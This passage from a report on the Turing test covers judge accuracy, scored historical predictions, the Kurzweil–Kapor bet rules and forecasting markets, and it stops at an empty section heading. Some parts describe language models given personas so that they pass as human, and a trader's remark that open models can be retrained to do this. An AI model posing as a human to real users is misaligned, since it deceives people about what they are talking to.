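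Voting accounts for part of that result. If five readers are each right 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong about once in 300 articles. A long expert test could use panels too. But voting lowers accuracy when most judges make the same mistake. If each judge is right only 27% of the time, like those who met GPT-4.5 with its persona, a panel of five would be right about 13% of the time.

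An article also gives a reader much more text than a short chat does, and its author usually hasn't adopted a persona. The evidence from tests closer to Turing's is weaker. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, 33 AI experts caught more machine answers than other judges did, but they were no better at recognising people's answers. Practice with feedback brought only small gains, which were not statistically significant. Accuracy at judging eye movements, for example, rose from 57.5% to 62%. The practice was short, so the experiment is weak evidence of what months of it could achieve.

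Frequent chatbot users also had an advantage in *Beyond pass or fail*, but only under some conditions. They were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, and they had learned to look at punctuation and typing errors instead of length. They were no better when asked to pick out the human's answer, and frequent use had made no difference in the experiments with GPT-4. Since participants chose how much to use chatbots, frequent use may not have caused the better performance.

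Together, these studies suggest that people learn how a particular generation of models usually writes. This helps them recognize those models, but the knowledge goes out of date, and a persona prompt can mislead judges who rely on it. Expert judges would need recent practice with models set up to pass as human, and nobody has yet tested judges trained in that way over several hours.

### Is human writing drifting towards AI style?

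The difference between people and machines can also shrink because people change. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that a model helped write, but their audiences still heard those words from a person and could pick them up in turn.

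Such drift reduces *d* in the formula for exchanges, even if the machine doesn't change. If people's writing moved halfway towards the machine's, the signal would halve, and a judge would need four times as many exchanges to reach the same accuracy. Judges would also be more likely to mistake real people for machines, as they already did with a third of them in the two-party test of 2024.

The effect on Turing tests is probably small so far, because "delve" is used mainly in lectures and reports, while the most successful personas write short, careless messages with plenty of slang. People may also start to avoid words and punctuation that readers associate with AI, which would make human writing less like AI writing until developers caught up. Detection software has to adjust whether the two become more alike or less. A classifier trained on human writing from before 2022 could wrongly flag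 a growing number of people, so its makers would need recent text that they knew was written without AI, which is becoming harder to find.

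## How accurate were earlier predictions about the test?

Most well-known predictions about the Turing test either specified no conditions or were wrong by decades. Some people expected success far too early and others far too late, and Turing arguably made both mistakes within two years. Several of these predictions looked about fifty years ahead, so their record roughly indicates how much to trust a forecast for 2076.

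### Turing's two dates

In 1950, Turing predicted how much memory computers would have, how accurate judges would be and what educated people would think by about the year 2000. He admitted he had no very convincing arguments for his views.

Turing expected computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of the time held about 165,000 binary digits, so he was predicting a roughly 6,000-fold increase. The typical computer had reached the predicted capacity by the time Jim Gray, a Microsoft researcher who had just won the Turing Award, reviewed the forecast in *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). Gray called this part of the forecast astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic.

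Turing was probably wrong, though, about how much memory the game would need. He wrote that he would be surprised if it took more than 10⁹ binary digits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed the five-minute test, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, roughly 6,500 times Turing's estimate. Smaller models might pass too, but nobody has shown that a model can pass with only 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

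Turing's forecast that average judges would be right at most 70% of the time took longer to come true. In 2000, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman's review of the test's first fifty years, *Turing Test*, described this as still a challenge. GPT-4 reached the mark in a two-party test in 2023, and GPT-4.5 far surpassed it in a three-party test in 2025, so Turing's date was 23 to 25 years too early.

Turing also believed that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gray observed in 1999 that few people called computers intelligent, so the prediction was wrong at the time. It is harder to score today. Some chatbots display the word "thinking" while they prepare an answer, but anyone who says that they literally think can still expect to be contradicted. Scoring the prediction would take a poll, though Turing ridiculed the idea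 of using a Gallup poll to decide whether machines can think.

In January 1952, Turing gave a much later date in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", a phrase used by the mathematician Max Newman, another of the speakers. The speakers read from a script they had revised beforehand, Turing most of all, so this was probably a considered view. Proudfoot concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000.

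The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Turing had different tests in mind, because a machine that fools 30% of judges clearly stands some chance. If "no questions barred" means only that judges may ask anything, his second date was much too late, since the judges in San Diego could do that and GPT-4.5 passed 27 years before the earliest date he allowed. If he was imagining a long interrogation by someone as sharp as Newman, he meant something close to the long expert test, and he may still be right.

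### Naive judges and little time

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expected the first claims of success to be weak ones. Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, set out four levels:

1. Programs arguably match people in narrow areas, such as chess or diagnosing illness.
2. Programs clearly match or beat people at many such tasks, and people rely on them.
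3. A single system arguably passes the full Turing test, but critics dispute the method.
4. No reasonable person familiar with the field doubts that computers can pass.

Kurzweil expected the first reports of level 3 between 2000 and 2009, followed by decades of controversy. He expected level 4 between 2020 and 2070, and later bet on 2029. He predicted critics would object that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time. He thought the technology of 1990 was almost good enough if the judges were naive enough and the conversations short enough.

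A contest in Boston soon proved him right about that. Hugh Loebner had founded a yearly prize for the most human-like program and set aside $100,000 for the first to pass a full Turing test. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could pass the full test, so they restricted each conversation to one topic and told judges to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". They recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Equipment failures left only two of the four planned human players and cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about 7.

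Five of the ten judges thought the winning program was human. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so a reply that made no sense could pass for whimsy. When Shieber later asked him how he would have exposed the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules did not allow, and waiting for the program to repeat it. Three judges thought a woman who talked about Shakespeare was a computer, at least one of them because she knew so much.

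Half the judges were wrong after seven minutes, so by the numbers alone, Turing's forecast had come true nine years early. The restrictions explain most of that success. The scoring may also have contributed. Each judge had to name at least two players as human, and only two humans were left, so a judge who mistook one of them for a computer had to call a program human. The contest's director accepted that this could have forced two of the judges' errors.

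The organisers later lifted the limit on topics, but entrants kept looking for characters whose odd answers could be excused. *Human-Computer Conversation* mentions a winning program of the late 1990s whose character was a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island. Shieber traces the trick to PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. In an experiment published in 1972, psychiatrists who read its conversations and those of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, perhaps because people expect a paranoid patient to be evasive. Nobody had won the Loebner reward for a full pass by the time of *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), and the contest has since ended.

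The most famous claim of success came in June 2014, at an event that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London. The developers of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had given it the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused mistakes in its English and gaps in its knowledge. After five-minute conversations, 10 of the 30 judges (33%) took it for a human. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, because the result exceeded the 30% implied by Turing's forecast.

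IEEE Spectrum rejects the claim, although Turing would not have objected to the disguise, since he said in 1952 that the machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more human. The pass mark and the number of judges are better grounds for doubt. If 30 judges tossed coins, ten or fewer would call the program human only about 5% of the time, so 33% is probably worse than chance. It is also close to ELIZA's 27% with Prolific workers in San Diego, and with samples of this size, the six-point gap could easily be luck.

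Like Goostman, GPT-4.5 played a young person, but a 19-year-old who knows internet slang has fewer excuses for a senseless answer than a foreign child does. GPT-4.5 also had to win half of its games, and ELIZA faced the same judges. Kurzweil's forecast for level 3 was fairly accurate, since the claim that Goostman had passed came only five years after the period he predicted, and critics attacked it much as he had expected.

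### Could a machine pass at all?

Some philosophers doubted that any machine would pass the test in the foreseeable future. In 1971, as Saygin and colleagues recount, Richard Purtill called the imitation game science fiction and promised to eat his computer library if anyone had a notion of how to build a machine that could play it. Geoffrey Sampson replied two years later that most of the obstacles were practical ones that engineers might overcome. Purtill gave no date, so we can't say when he was proved wrong. But he was right that the programming techniques people could imagine in 1971 would not be enough.

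In 1990, the cognitive scientist Robert French claimed that only a computer that had experienced the world as people do could pass the Turing test. To detect any other computer, he proposed that the judge first ask a large sample of people to rate strange things from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a computer company or banana splits as medicine. The judge would then put the same questions to both witnesses and choose the one whose answers were closer to the average as the human. French thought that a machine without a human body and past might guess a few answers but could never match the full set of average ratings.

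Language models have no such past, so their success in the short test contradicts French's claim for tests as researchers now run them. Judges almost never ask questions like his, though a determined judge might still catch a model that way. But French's rule can fail because real people also differ from the average. Suppose a person's ratings scatter around the average with a standard deviation of σ, while the machine typically misses it by *b*. Over many questions, the average squared distance is σ² for the person and *b*² for the machine, so the judge picks the machine as the human whenever *b* is smaller than σ. If people typically differ from the average by 2 points, a machine that misses it by 1.5 will usually win. Predicting how people typically answer is close to what pretraining teaches a model to do.

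In 2000, French ended a review of the test's first fifty years by predicting how people would use it. He wrote that machines might one day have such advanced abilities that people would ask whether it was wrong to exploit or destroy them. He expected people to decide how humanlike these machines were using something very much like Turing's test. He placed this in the far future, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

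Gray was more hopeful about the test itself. In 1999 he expected a machine to win the imitation game at least 30% of the time within fifty years, because the largest computers were approaching the capacity of simple brains. But he thought existing software was not on track to pass in the next decade and that "something quite different" was needed. All of this turned out to be right, though fifty years is a long window and 30% is the easiest of the common pass marks.

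A survey from 2009 is easier to score because it asked for probabilities. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, by the research group AI Impacts, 21 people at a conference on human-level AI estimated when a machine would pass the test. Their median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When some asked which version of the test to consider, the researchers told them to imagine an hour-long one, because a chatbot might trick its way through five minutes. AI Impacts suspects that people who attend such conferences are unusually optimistic.

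If the probability rose evenly between 2020 and 2040, it had reached about 20% when GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test in 2025. A model therefore passed the short test somewhat earlier than these supposed optimists expected one to pass the test in general. Their dates may still prove about right for the hour-long version.

### The record as of December 2026

| Who and when | Prediction | By when | Outcome |
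|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computers store about 10⁹ binary digits | About 2000 | Correct |
| Turing, 1950 | That much storage is enough to play the game well | About 2000 | Probably far too low |
| Turing, 1950 | An average judge is right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Came true 23 to 25 years late |
| Turing, 1950 | People can speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | 2000 | Wrong in 2000, unclear now |
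| Turing, 1952 | No machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 2052 at the earliest | Wrong for the short test, open for the long expert test |
| Purtill, 1971 | No machine can play the game | The foreseeable future | Too vague to score |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | First disputed reports of a full pass | 2000 to 2009 | Five years late, counting from Goostman |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A pass that no informed person disputes | 2020 to 2070 | Open |
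| French, 1990 | Only a machine with human-like experience can pass | No date | Wrong for the short test, untested with his own questions |
| Gray, 1999 | Existing software is not on track to pass | 2009 | Correct |
| Gray, 1999 | A machine wins at least 30% of games | 2049 | Correct, after 26 years |
| French, 2000 | People judge the moral claims of machines by a similar test | The far future | Open |
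| Conference survey, 2009 | 10%, 50% and 90% chances of a pass | 2020, 2040 and 2075 | Short test passed in 2025, hour-long test open |

### Conditions and methods

Several of these predictions can be judged in two ways because the people who made them didn't describe the test. Turing's 1950 forecast was unusual in specifying the kind of judge, the time limit and the score. But he didn't say how many judges there should be or how to choose them, so the makers of a weak program could claim to have met it. Kurzweil avoided this problem by predicting two events, one disputed and one not. His dates put these up to seventy years apart, which is longer than Turing's error.

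Few people foresaw how machines would pass. Kurzweil thought that level 4 would need vast knowledge bases of common sense. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, their own account of the 2009 survey, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported that no specific technical approach had strong support, though probability theory had the most. Most respondents preferred to combine several approaches. Most also doubted that even $100 billion a year would speed up progress much, and some thought it would slow research down. Companies with huge budgets later succeeded by training one kind of neural network on very large amounts of text. That doesn't prove the same money would have worked in 2009, when chips were slower and nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's models.

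One respondent saw no good reason to spend money on teaching a machine to imitate human quirks. Companies didn't have to, because models picked up the ability by learning to predict what people write. Gray had the order of events wrong. He expected that a machine able to pass the test in English could then learn a second language and translate faithfully, but the transformer, which led to the models that passed, was originally designed for translation.

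Turing came closest to predicting how such programs would be built. He calculated that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, would need fifty years to write the program by hand, and proposed teaching a "child machine" instead, partly through rewards and punishments. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that today's models fulfil his prediction because they learn from experience instead of following prepared answers. The comparison is fair with regard to learning, but it is based on how the models work, not on results with judges. Gonçalves also concedes that the models learn very inefficiently. Turing imagined something like the low-energy brain of a child at school, while a language model has to read far more text than a person could in a lifetime.

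### What this implies for 2076

Research on forecasting gives mixed evidence on whether to trust predictions more than ten years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked the predictions of political and economic experts for two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Technology may be more predictable. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) checked 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. There are few such studies, because researchers have to wait decades for the outcomes and most old forecasts are too vague to score.

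Turing's record shows how large an ordinary error can be over fifty years. Kurzweil measured the error as the ratio of actual to predicted time, which is about 1.5 for Turing's prediction about judges (75 years instead of 50). If someone now expects an event in fifty years and could be wrong by the same factor in either direction, the event could come in 33 to 75 years, between 2059 and 2101. A single case can't show that 1.5 is typical, but Turing's forecast was fairly good, and an error of that size still gives a range of more than forty years.

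Machines have already passed the short test, so predictions about it require less foresight, and the main uncertainty is how judges will change. No one knows enough to give a single date for the long expert test. A forecaster could instead give probabilities for several dates, as the respondents did in 2009, and specify the judges, the length of the test and the pass mark in advance.

Predictions about what people will do or believe also need a clear measure. Turing's forecast about educated opinion is the only one of his 1950 predictions that nobody can yet settle, because he gave no way to measure it. A prediction that the test will be routine coursework in 2076 would be just as hard to check unless the forecaster said which courses count and how many of them must assign the test.

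## When do forecasters expect a long expert test to be passed?

As of October 2025, forecasters gave a machine even odds of passing a long expert test by May 2029. A similar test, due by the end of 2029, is meant to decide a bet that Kurzweil made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Users of one forecasting site gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, while traders on another gave him little more than 50%. Progress in AI may not close that gap, because someone also has to run the test, supply a machine that tries to pass and settle disputes about the rules.

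### The rules of the bet

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, with Kurzweil betting that one will. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes the procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor each join a committee or name someone to serve instead, and those two members choose a third. The committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Whoever calls for the test provides one computer as the fourth witness. Each judge chats by text with each witness for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

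The computer has to meet two conditions:

- Each judge says whether each witness is a human or a machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
- Each judge ranks the witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

All of this makes up one trial, and a session has at least three. The general rules don't specify how many trials the computer has to win.

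The human witnesses and the machine may both invent a life history. The witnesses must respond in as human a way as possible, but they don't have to help the judges expose the machine. The judges don't have to be experts either. The bet will therefore involve a long expert test only if the committee chooses informed judges and gives the witnesses suitable instructions, both of which Kapor can press for.

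The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence hasn't been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. Judges therefore can't use detection software, even though GPT-5 was much better than people at recognising its own writing. A literal reading might exclude people who rely on a chatbot at work, so the committee would have to decide how strictly to apply the definition.

### What Kapor and Kurzweil argued

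Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a computer cannot talk convincingly about being human because it has no body, senses or feelings. Kurzweil expected machines to get much of their knowledge from scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they know about physical sensation and emotion. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack that knowledge, he argued, and a clever, determined judge could expose the gaps.

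Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people and watching them interact online. He also said scientists would work out how the brain produces emotion and copy the process. He set aside the question of whether a machine could really be conscious, because the Turing test measures only performance.

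Both men were partly wrong about how machines would learn. Developers did not need to copy the brain, and today's models got most of their knowledge from text, the method Kapor expected to fail. In the short tests, questions about human experience were among the least useful to judges. But Kapor imagined a judge "bent on exposing" the machine, and most of the judges in these tests made small talk. The rock-climbing experiment, in which the model was unconvincing about fear, partly supports his argument.

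Kurzweil also thought that a machine would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass, because an invented past is harder to defend than a real one. This is less of a problem for a language model than he supposed. The software can send the model the whole conversation before every reply, so it doesn't have to remember what it said an hour ago. But the model still has to invent a consistent life story, and a judge with two hours can ask about many details.

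### From one judge to three

Suppose each judge independently calls the computer human with probability *p*. All three do so with probability *p*³, and exactly two do so with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The computer therefore fools at least two judges with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A majority vote increases whatever advantage one side has. The computer fools a majority 22% of the time if *p* is 0.3 and 82% of the time if *p* is 0.73.

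GPT-4.5's win rate with its persona prompt was also 73%, but that doesn't give it an 82% chance of fooling Kurzweil and Kapor's judges. In San Diego, each judge compared one machine with one person, so a perfect imitation would have scored 50%. In the bet, a judge who knows that one of the four witnesses is a machine but can't tell which will pick the right one a quarter of the time, so a perfect imitation has a *p* of 0.75. If the judges don't know how many machines there are, *p* could be higher or lower, because they might call all four witnesses human or suspect them all.

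Two hours also give a judge far more evidence than five minutes. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a judge would have about 88 exchanges with each witness, enough for even weak clues to add up. The judges may also know more about language models than students and online workers.

The three verdicts are also not fully independent, because all the judges meet the same computer and the same three people. If one of those people writes like a chatbot, every judge may suspect that person. In the extreme case, where the judges always agree, the computer's chance of fooling a majority is *p*, or 73% instead of 82%.

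### What the ranking adds

The ranking protects the test from gullible judges. If all three judges called every witness human, the computer would easily meet the first condition, but it would still fail if they all ranked it last.

The ranking also makes the test surprisingly hard, even for a perfect imitation. Suppose the judges can't tell the four witnesses apart, so each ranks them at random and names the lowest as the machine. Half the time the computer's median rank is 3 or 4, which always meets the ranking condition because only one witness can have a median of 4. A median of 2 is sometimes enough because of ties with the human witnesses, which adds about 6 percentage points, and a median of 1 never is. The computer therefore meets the condition 56% of the time. Whenever it does, it has also fooled at least two judges, so this is also its chance of winning the trial.

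What this means for the bet depends on the rule that nobody has written yet:

| Trials the computer must win | Chance for a perfect imitation |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% |
| At least two of three | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

These figures assume the trials are independent. A machine could do better by seeming more human than the people it competes with, as GPT-4.5 did in five-minute games, but judges with more time and better information may be harder to mislead. If the committee required three wins out of three, Kurzweil would probably lose even if nobody could distinguish the machine from a person.

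### A median of 2029

Metaculus is a website that combines users' forecasts of events. In October 2025, the median answer from 175 forecasters to its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. They gave a 25% chance of a pass before 9 November 2026 and a 25% chance of a pass after October 2033. The 2009 conference survey had a median of 2040 for an hour-long test, so the expected date is now about eleven years earlier.

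The site defines an adversarial test as one in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human. The question covers only high-quality tests that an AI should find extremely difficult to pass without wide knowledge, common sense and skill at deception. These conditions are close to this report's definition of the long expert test, and stricter than those of the bet.

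*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked the site's users about the bet itself. By October 2025, 525 forecasters had answered, and they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. That is hard to reconcile with the other forecast, whose median of May 2029 and upper quartile of October 2033 imply a chance of only about 54% by the end of 2029, or a little more if the probability is concentrated soon after the median. The bet's looser rules may account for some of the 30-point difference, as may its scheduled 2029 session, since no one has to stage the other test. Different people also answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap.

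Another Metaculus question makes a Turing test one of several requirements for the first "general AI". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The median date on Metaculus was February 2033 around June 2026 and 8 November 2030 later that year.

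Passing the two-hour test is one of the question's requirements for general AI, so a machine must be able to pass it by the time general AI arrives. Forecasters give even odds of general AI by November 2030, so they should give at least even odds that a machine will be able to pass the test by then. They also put a 25% chance on general AI by late March 2028, which implies at least that chance for the test. In 2026, the forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test may well have moved to an earlier date too, but its latest known value is more than a year old.

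Such forecasts can change quickly. The site also asks about "weakly general" AI, a lower standard. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median for it had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without an announcement of weakly general AI, and the median is now September 2027. If new models can move a median by 16 years, the dates reflect the latest news as much as any settled model of progress.

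### An 85% chance or a coin toss?

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions mainly with play money, have been less confident that Kurzweil will win. They gave him a 58% chance in April 2025, according to Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a related question. In June 2026 his chance was 54%, with 985 traders, according to Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*, which lists markets by the user who opened the main market on the bet.

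| Forecast | Site | Value | Date, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Metaculus | Median 10 May 2029 | October 2025 |
| Kurzweil wins the bet | Metaculus | 85% | October 2025 |
| Kurzweil wins the bet | Manifold | 58% | April 2025 |
| Kurzweil wins the bet | Accrue, listing a Manifold market | 54% | June 2026 |
| General AI, including a two-hour test | Metaculus | Median 8 November 2030 | October 2026 |
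| High-quality Turing test | Manifold | Mean 2036 | March 2026 |

*Forecasting AGI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggested that the two sites might differ on artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they define it differently. That may be right, but definitions explain their gap over the bet less well. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists a related market with the same title as Barnett's question, and traders in that market put the chance at 55%.

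Incentives may explain part of the gap. A trader who agrees with the 85% forecast could buy at 54 and expect a good return, but would have to wait until 2030 unless the price rose sooner. Many traders may prefer questions that pay out within weeks, leaving fewer people to correct a price they think is wrong. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That record can cover only resolved questions, so it is weak evidence about one that has several years to run.

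### Why the expected year misleads

*AGI When?*, on Manifold, asks in what year an AI system will be able to pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The site displays an "expected" year, which has risen and fallen considerably. It was 2032 probably in late 2024, 2031 in April 2025, and 2034 by May 2025. Two readings from early 2026 were 2036 and 2038. At some point, probably between those dates, it was 2046.

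The expected year is a mean, not a median. Traders buy shares in individual years up to 2049, and the last one covers everything from 2049 onwards, including the possibility that no machine ever passes. The site multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose traders put 60% on 2028 and 40% on the last option:

0.6 × 2028 + 0.4 × 2049 = 2036.4

Nobody in this example thinks 2036 is a likely year, and the median is 2028. If traders move 10 percentage points from 2028 to the last option, the mean rises to 2038.5. A mean of 2046 would require 86% on the last option. Some traders who choose the last option may expect slow progress, but others may doubt that anyone will ever run the test.

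One trader noticed the problem in 2025, when the displayed year was 2031 but the years from 2025 to 2029 had 62% of the probability. The median was therefore 2029 at the latest, close to the Metaculus forecast. The cap also distorts the figure in the other direction, since a trader who expects a pass in 2090 counts as expecting one in 2049.

The market may also have too few active traders to keep its prices sensible. In an earlier discussion recorded on Manifold, a trader complained that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044 and that one person could shift the mean considerably. For these reasons, a change of several years in this figure is poor evidence that people have changed their minds about AI.

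### Why better models didn't bring the date forward

When *AGI When?* opened, the Metaculus forecasts were about 88% for the bet and July 2028 for a high-quality test. By October 2025 they had moved to 85% and May 2029. Between those dates, GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test. One trader called this strong evidence that AI would soon pass the full test. Others replied that five minutes with ordinary judges was very different from hours with AI experts.

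A median forecast can move later just because time passes. If forecasters think a pass is equally likely in every month, each month without one moves the median a month later. The figures for autumn 2025 fit this pattern. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a median of 11 April 2029 in September and 10 May 2029 about a month later. The number of forecasters rose only from 174 to 175, so few new people were adding their views.

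Forecasters may also doubt that the test will take place. Traders on Manifold pointed out that nobody seemed to have planned one, apart from the session the bet requires in 2029. If no computer passes by the deadline, Kapor wins, even if this is only because the organisers never found suitable judges. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the session goes ahead and, if it does, a 90% chance that someone supplies a machine set up to pass. Kurzweil's chance of winning is then at most 81%, even if that machine is certain to succeed. Better models make the machine more likely to succeed, but do little to make it more likely that the session goes ahead or that someone supplies a suitable machine.

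Several traders thought the larger obstacle was the lack of a model that would pose as human, because leading developers train theirs not to. One sold their shares for this reason, expecting a delay of years until a less careful company built one. The short tests suggest that this worry is exaggerated. GPT-5 needed only a persona prompt to pass a 15-minute test, and anyone can download LLaMa and retrain it. But the strongest models can't be downloaded, and a model that keeps up its persona for 15 minutes may drop it during two hours of attempts to make it do so.

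Traders also disagree about what they are betting on. The market's title mentions AGI, and some treat the Turing test as a stand-in for general intelligence. One cited a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Another objected that an honest, well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by a group of experienced forecasters, also argued that AI could transform the economy while people could still tell it from a human. The commenter added that a machine that passed the test might have little economic effect, perhaps because it cost too much or regulators restricted it.

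### Who decides?

The wording of these questions could change their answers. *AGI When?* concerns when a system capable of passing exists, so an administrator could in principle accept strong indirect evidence. The Metaculus question concerns when an AI first passes. A capable model that nobody tests would therefore count only for *AGI When?*.

Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves in Kurzweil's favor only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he won. No other Turing test counts, not even a flawless two-hour experiment with expert judges and hundreds of games. Some traders think the most likely outcome is that Kurzweil or Kapor concedes without a test. The general rules have no procedure for a concession, but the foundation could presumably accept one.

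Traders have also argued about whether Kapor should win if judges recognise the machine only because it is too clever. One suggested that claiming victory on those grounds would violate the spirit of the bet. Another disagreed because Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely, not about intelligence alone. The rules support the second view, since they require the computer to respond in as human a way as possible, and a witness who knows everything fails to do that. Kurzweil and Kapor could still reopen the question, because they may change the general rules if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent.

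Kurzweil or any other committee member may call a session before the final one in 2029 if they raise the money, although the foundation may refuse to run more than two early sessions. A failure wouldn't end the bet, so extra sessions can only help Kurzweil. If a perfect imitation had to win two trials out of three, its chance of passing at least once would rise from 59% with one session to 93% with three, assuming the results were independent. No early session appears to have taken place. Even a failed one would give forecasters their first result from a two-hour test against people whose job is to catch the machine.

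## Is the Turing test becoming a routine course exercise?

Students at several universities now run Turing tests in class, but there is no evidence that many courses include them. Students can run a test themselves, acting as judges and witnesses, or they can build or prompt a machine and see whether it passes. Classes have been running tests for more than ten years, in philosophy, writing and communication courses as well as in computer science. Building a machine that might pass has become cheap and quick, but no published class exercise appears to have produced one that passed a fair short test.

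### Classroom tests before language models

*The Turing Test in the Classroom* (Torrey, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-party test with 78 first-year students at St. Lawrence University, a small American liberal-arts college. Each student was a judge, a human witness or a transcriber. The transcribers typed the judges' questions into Cleverbot, a web chatbot that learned phrases from its users, and copied its replies back. After five minutes, the judge labelled the witness human or computer. Judges labelled Cleverbot human in 27 of 74 conversations (36%) and their fellow students human in 88 of 117 (75%). Cleverbot did slightly better than Eugene Goostman, which is another reason not to take Goostman's pass seriously.

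The students played in eight groups of about ten, and the results varied widely. Judges in one group recognised all 15 human witnesses they met. In another, they recognised only 8 of 15 and took Cleverbot for a person half the time. With ten Cleverbot conversations in a group, chance alone would make the scores vary by about 15 percentage points. A teacher who ran only one group could easily leave students with a false idea of what chatbots can do.

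The students came from two courses, one of which had spent a unit on the debate about the test. Judges from that course were right 74% of the time, compared with 66% for judges from the other course. Torrey and colleagues think the extra preparation is the most likely explanation, but with only about 100 verdicts from each course, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Torrey and colleagues suggested four uses for the test. It could attract first-year students to computer science, give psychology and statistics students practice in designing experiments, or serve as a hands-on activity in philosophy or AI courses. Advanced programming students could also write the chat software. The researchers thought the need for this software was probably the main reason few teachers ran the test, and they offered their own to any teacher who asked.

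In New Zealand, school students could already earn marks for running a Turing test. Newton's *Artificial Intelligence* is an unofficial guide to one part of AS91636, a national school assessment in digital technologies. Students work in pairs and run two tests with different chatbots, taking turns as judge. In each test, the judge has one conversation with the classmate and one with the chatbot, neither longer than about 16 lines. The grade depends on the written report, not on whether the judge was right. Students can pass with about two pages describing the test. For a higher grade, they also explain three or four of the chatbots' tricks, such as answering a question with another question. For the top grade, they also discuss real-world uses. Students could choose other topics for the assessment, and it isn't clear how many chose this one.

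Newton wrote the guide for an online textbook, the *CS Field Guide*. The textbook's chapter "Chatterbots and the Turing test" avoids the software problem by using paper. The judge waits in the hallway and slides questions under the door. Inside, a classmate tosses a coin to decide whether the human or the chatbot goes first, then takes exactly a minute over every reply so that the judge can't use speed to tell them apart. The chapter's statement that no chatbot has passed is out of date.

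*Computer Science class creates bots that talk back* (Delker, 2016) describes a contest held around the same time in an introductory AI course at the University of New Mexico, for which 22 teams each built a chatbot. They began at the start of the semester, and the best eight teams presented their bots in early October. Classmates voted on how believable, funny and well informed the bots were. One winner, Cult-Bot, assembled its answers from quotations by the Dalai Lama and others. The other, Trump-Bot, combined machine learning with stock answers about China, Mexico, trade and jobs, which it gave regardless of the question. One team's bot said the square root of 4 was "15 puppies". Lydia Tapia, who taught the course, wanted students to learn how to build and query a store of knowledge on one subject. The university called the event a Turing test, but the voters evidently knew they were watching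 bots, and no bot had to compete with a hidden person.

### What students do now

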